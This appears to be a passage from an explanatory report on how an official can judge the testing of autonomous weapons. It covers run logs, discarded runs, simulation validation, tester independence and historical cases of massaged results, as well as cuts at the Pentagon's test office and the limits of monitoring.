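More is known about the cause of the April 2026 crash of a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft built by General Atomics. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president, David Alexander, traced the crash to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. An autopilot controls how an aircraft flies, so a fault in it can cause a crash even when the software that chooses the mission's next step has made a sound decision. Testers should therefore also record what the system ordered and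 what the vehicle then did, and rerun the permanent set when either the autopilot or the decision software changes.

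## Judging whether the set of variants was good enough

Suppose an army official receives a test report on the weapon in the street. The testers did 430 runs, 400 in simulation and 30 on a range, and the weapon passed 412 of them, or 96 per cent. The official wasn't at the tests and can't repeat them, but she has to decide whether infantry can rely on the weapon.

She should start with the run log rather than the pass rate. The log lists every run in order, with its date, software version, conditions, ground truth, result and, if the testers discarded it, the reason. She can use it to answer most of the questions below in an afternoon. If the testers can't supply a log, she can't check their conclusions.

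| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Which conditions never occurred together? | "We covered every condition", with no list of missing combinations |
| Who set the worst case, and from what evidence? | The manufacturer set it, or the limit falls just inside what the weapon can handle |
| What was true in each uncertain run, and who knew? | Nobody decided whether residents were present, or the supervisor could guess |
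| When did the team write the expected behaviour? | The entries have no date, or they are later than the first runs |
| What changed after the first results? | The report pools several software versions, or a limit moved after a failure |
| Which runs did the team discard? | Most of them were failures |
| Which results come from simulation? | The report gives one pass rate for simulated and live runs |
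| Did the team test what soldiers will get? | The tested weapon had different sensors or software, or engineers stood by to help |

A team that changed one condition at a time can truthfully report that it covered every condition, even though it never tested two degraded conditions together. The official can use the log to count the missing pairs and ask why each is missing. The reason may be innocent, such as high wind on the day of the smoke runs, but the pair is still untested.

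Discarded runs can change a result even more. Suppose a weapon fails 20 of 200 runs, or 10 per cent. The team then discards 20 runs because of faults in the range equipment, and 15 of those were failures. That leaves five failures in 180 runs, or less than 3 per cent. If the equipment broke down equally often in passes and failures, only about two of the discarded runs would have been failures. Faulty equipment can cause a failure, so some imbalance is possible, but whoever decides whether a run is valid should do so without knowing its result.

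Testing often falls short even in large US programmes. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office judged the testing of 16 systems adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, counting systems of all kinds, not just autonomous ones. The problems included tested systems that differed from those troops received, unvalidated simulations and untested intended uses.

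### Checking the simulation against field trials

The official's report includes 18 failures. If nine of them happened in live runs on the range, the weapon failed 30 per cent of those runs but only about 2 per cent of its simulated ones. The testers may have used the range only for the hardest conditions, so the official should compare live and simulated runs of the same variants. If the gap remains, the simulation is probably too easy.

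Engineers call this comparison *validation*. It works best when the team plans it:

1. Choose a few variants, including some that combine degraded conditions and some close to the point where the weapon starts to fail.
2. Run them in simulation and record dated predictions before anyone goes to the range.
3. Do the field trials, measuring the actual smoke, wind and radio signal.
4. Run the simulation again with the measured values, because the real smoke will not match the plan exactly.
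5. Compare the results and investigate any disagreement that remains.

Ten field runs are too few to confirm that a simulation is accurate, though they can reveal a bad one. Suppose the simulation predicts correct behaviour in 90 per cent of runs in thin smoke, but the weapon behaves correctly in only five of ten field runs. If the prediction were right, a result that bad would occur in about one in 600 such tests, so the simulation is almost certainly wrong. Eight correct runs out of ten would fit the prediction, but a weapon that behaves correctly only 60 per cent of the time would also get at least eight right in 17 per cent of such tests.

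Measurements provide more information about each run than a pass or a fail. The team can compare the distance at which the camera first detects the man, the time before the alert and the software's confidence. These measurements also reveal when a simulation predicts the right outcome for the wrong reason, such as when the simulated weapon holds fire because it never detected anyone.

As the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems advises, the team should treat a mismatch between simulated and field results as a likely flaw in the simulation, repair it and repeat the affected batches. The team has skipped this step if it blames "unusual weather on the day" and keeps the simulated results. Once engineers have adjusted the simulation to match ten field runs, they need new field runs to validate it, because it will now agree with those ten whether or not it is right. They also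 can't use trials in clear air to validate its predictions about smoke.

Programmes do not always set aside the money needed for validation. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies, and rejected one of each because there were too few resources to validate the simulations.

#### Breadth and fidelity

In the guidebook's cycle, the team runs large, cheap batches of simulations, then a few accurate tests, and compares the results to decide what to do next. If the two sets of results agree, the team adds components or widens the conditions and repeats the cycle, until it is testing the whole weapon in realistic operations. The team needs to test the whole weapon as well as its parts, because new behaviour can appear when the parts work together.

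The cycle helps manage the trade-off between the breadth of simulation and the fidelity of live tests. Even a billion simulated runs provide no evidence about drifting smoke if the simulated smoke never drifts, while 30 live runs leave most combinations untried, however good the runs are. The official should check that the team used the simulation to choose where to test live. Live runs do little to support the simulated ones if the team chose where to test for convenience.

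### Separating testers from developers

Developers can bias a test without meaning to. An engineer who has spent a year making a detector work in white smoke will tend to test it in white smoke. A separate team is more likely to try other kinds, such as the black smoke from burning tyres.

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 of December 2024, on operational testing, applies this separation to data by distinguishing four sets. Developers teach the model with a *training set* and adjust it with a *validation set*. They share a *test set* with the testers so that both measure the model in the same way. The developers never see the *independent test set*, which has no examples in common with the other three. It has to include new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones, to show whether the system copes with changing conditions.

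The official should ask which set produced the headline figure. The shared test set may come from the same population as the training data, so a detector trained on one city in daylight could score well on more pictures of that city in daylight. The manual also tells testers to define what makes a test adequate. Its examples include how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether features occur together in the data as they would in operations. Test plans must state which data are real and which are synthetic.

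Under the manual, the programme manager works with the test organisations to set up a "trusted agent", who helps develop and maintain the test data. A programme manager usually has to deliver on time and within budget, so the official should find out who pays the agent and who can see the withheld data.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A statement that the testing complied with the manual is therefore no evidence about tactics that a weapon learned by reinforcement learning.

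Neither the rule on withheld data nor the exclusion appears to have changed in 2026. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) lists no amendment to the manual in its official *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to 10 July 2026. That may change, as DOT&E announced in March that it would overhaul test policy and manuals. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, also reported plans for a second edition of the Pentagon's guidebook on testing AI during development, with new material on both techniques, but that guidebook advises on method and would not by itself change the manual.

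Keeping testers separate from a weapon's development can conflict with the sensible aim of involving them early. In December 2025 GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that testers contribute to plans for buying weapons. DOT&E also wants to reduce or remove the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Faults are cheaper to fix early, but testers who helped to shape a weapon may be reluctant to fail it, and may accidentally reveal what is in the withheld scenarios. A programme can have some testers help to write requirements and design the logs, while different people write the withheld scenarios and report to someone other than the programme manager.

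### How adverse results get set aside

Changes in record-keeping can hide bad test results. Defense-Aerospace's *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results* (2015) summarises an annual report in which the Pentagon's test office criticised the fighter's programme office. According to this summary, the programme claimed better reliability after changing how it recorded failures rather than fixing them. Analysts moved faults into categories that didn't affect the headline figures, and maintainers had to merge repeated faults into single entries. The programme also counted the flying hours of aircraft with older parts but left out new failures of those parts.

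In an invented example, a fleet flies 1,000 hours with ten failures, or one every 100 hours. If analysts exclude six of the failures but keep all the hours, the rate falls to one every 250 hours, even though the aircraft have not changed.

#### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise that combined live manoeuvres with simulation. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them, then attacked its fleet with many missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier, after which the organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise.

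Van Riper objected most to what happened next. By his account, the organisers told his side to leave air-defence equipment where the Americans could destroy it and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command during the exercise and complained that the military would claim to have validated ideas that it had protected from failure.

The organisers answered that the event was an experiment with new concepts, not a contest. Thousands of troops were available for a fixed period, and live events such as parachute drops had to go ahead on schedule. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving a side that had lost at the start allowed many more days of useful experimentation.

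That is a good defence of the restart, since sending 13,500 people home would have taught them little more. It doesn't justify treating the later American victory as evidence that the concepts worked. Joint Forces Command's own final report accepted that the limits on the opposing side had eventually scripted the outcome. The organisers could have recorded the loss of the fleet as the result of the first game, then recorded the rest as a second game and listed its restrictions.

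#### The Japanese games before Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese officers tested their plan to attack Midway in a war game. The best-known account comes from a post-war book by two naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice to decide the result of an attack by American land-based bombers, and ruled that nine hits had sunk the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three, so that only *Kaga* sank. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the game. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

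Historians dispute the common reading of this episode as officers simply ignoring a warning. Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was arguably realistic, because land-based aircraft hit no Japanese carriers in the real battle. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Fuchida is also a doubtful witness. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully argued in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that his famous claim about how close the Japanese were to launching their own attack was false.

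The games may have failed in a different way, by raising the right danger without producing a precaution that lasted. According to Fuchida and Okumiya, Ugaki asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, and got no convincing answer. Admiral Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, told the force to keep half its attack aircraft armed to attack ships. On the day of the battle, the carrier force's commander ordered those aircraft rearmed to bomb the island, before he knew that American carriers were nearby.

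An umpire may have good reason to overrule a result. The record should then contain both rulings and the reason for the change, and the team should continue the game from each ruling if it has time. The equivalent in a test report is a run that someone reclassified from fail to pass, and the official should read all of those runs herself.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In the United States, DOT&E does much of this checking. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including the failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The office also reviews and approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for the programmes it oversees.

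On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end contractor staffing within a week. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to an internal review, which found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

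Estimates of the office's original size vary. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians. The figures by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office seems to have regained some of the posts it lost.

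In an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argued that the cuts endangered troops and that the department had produced no analysis to justify them. Congress had already passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and Warren and Norcross said the department was not complying.

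The best evidence of the reorganisation's effects comes from GAO, which found that it had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the gaps in expertise include electronic warfare, which a reviewer must understand to judge whether a jamming variant was realistic.

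The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. GAO identified a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, since a smaller office is less likely to find such a case.

DOT&E says it has kept its objectivity and independence. The share of testing it judged adequate in the 2025 fiscal year was similar to the share in the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended four months after the order, so much of that testing probably happened before the cuts.

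In 2026 the office removed its annual reports from its public website, so outsiders now have less information. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said the reports were removed because adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them. That concern is plausible, but copies of the older reports were already circulating. POGO, a watchdog group, has also republished them, so the removal will hide future findings more than past ones.

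### Conditions that nobody listed

A sceptic could object to relying on the result even if the variants were well chosen, the simulation valid and the testers independent. War produces conditions that nobody listed, and an enemy will look for them. A long list of passes may then do harm by leading a commander to trust the weapon in situations the testers never considered. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system in much this way before it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

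The Pentagon's own advisers accept that many AI systems can't be tested comprehensively. Jordan and Sparrow's presentation includes the statement that such testing is "no longer feasible" for them, and the guidebook on autonomous systems gives the same warning. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore define assurance more narrowly, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will work without unacceptable risk *within its defined scope*. Several of them work in the Pentagon's AI office, which wants to field AI faster. They say that some risk always remains, that someone has to accept it, and that the system needs revalidation at intervals or when something changes. Limits on use, monitoring and continued testing are supposed to deal with whatever the original tests missed.

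Limits on area and time are the strongest of these protections, because they work even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. If its navigation and clock are right, a weapon that can fire only at three façades for ten minutes can't kill anyone in the next district or on the following day, though it can still kill people behind those façades. A limit such as "do not use in smoke" is weaker, because it depends on detecting the smoke.

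A monitor can catch an unexpected cause only if it measures the effect. If a shell hits a flour mill and fills the street with white dust, a visibility sensor will react even though nobody planned for flour dust. But if residents start carrying curtain rods to make stretchers and the software labels the rods as rifles with high confidence, the monitor will not raise an alarm, because the air is clear, the radio link works and the position is correct.

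The Department of Defense guidebook allows weaker evidence for certification when a weapon carries a validated monitor that can step in to prevent unsafe actions. That is reasonable for dangers the monitor can detect, but for other dangers the official should ask for as much evidence as she would without a monitor. She should also ask whether anyone has tested the monitor in conditions its designers had not seen.

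Continued testing can address a surprise only after someone has encountered it, and that first encounter may kill people. It also needs people to collect incidents, write new variants and order a weapon out of service. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

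The objection therefore refutes the claim that a weapon is safe because it passed every scenario. It is weaker against the claim that a weapon passed these scenarios and will operate only within enforceable limits. The official can approve the weapon on those terms, but she should set an expiry date so that the approval lapses if nobody does the follow-up tests.
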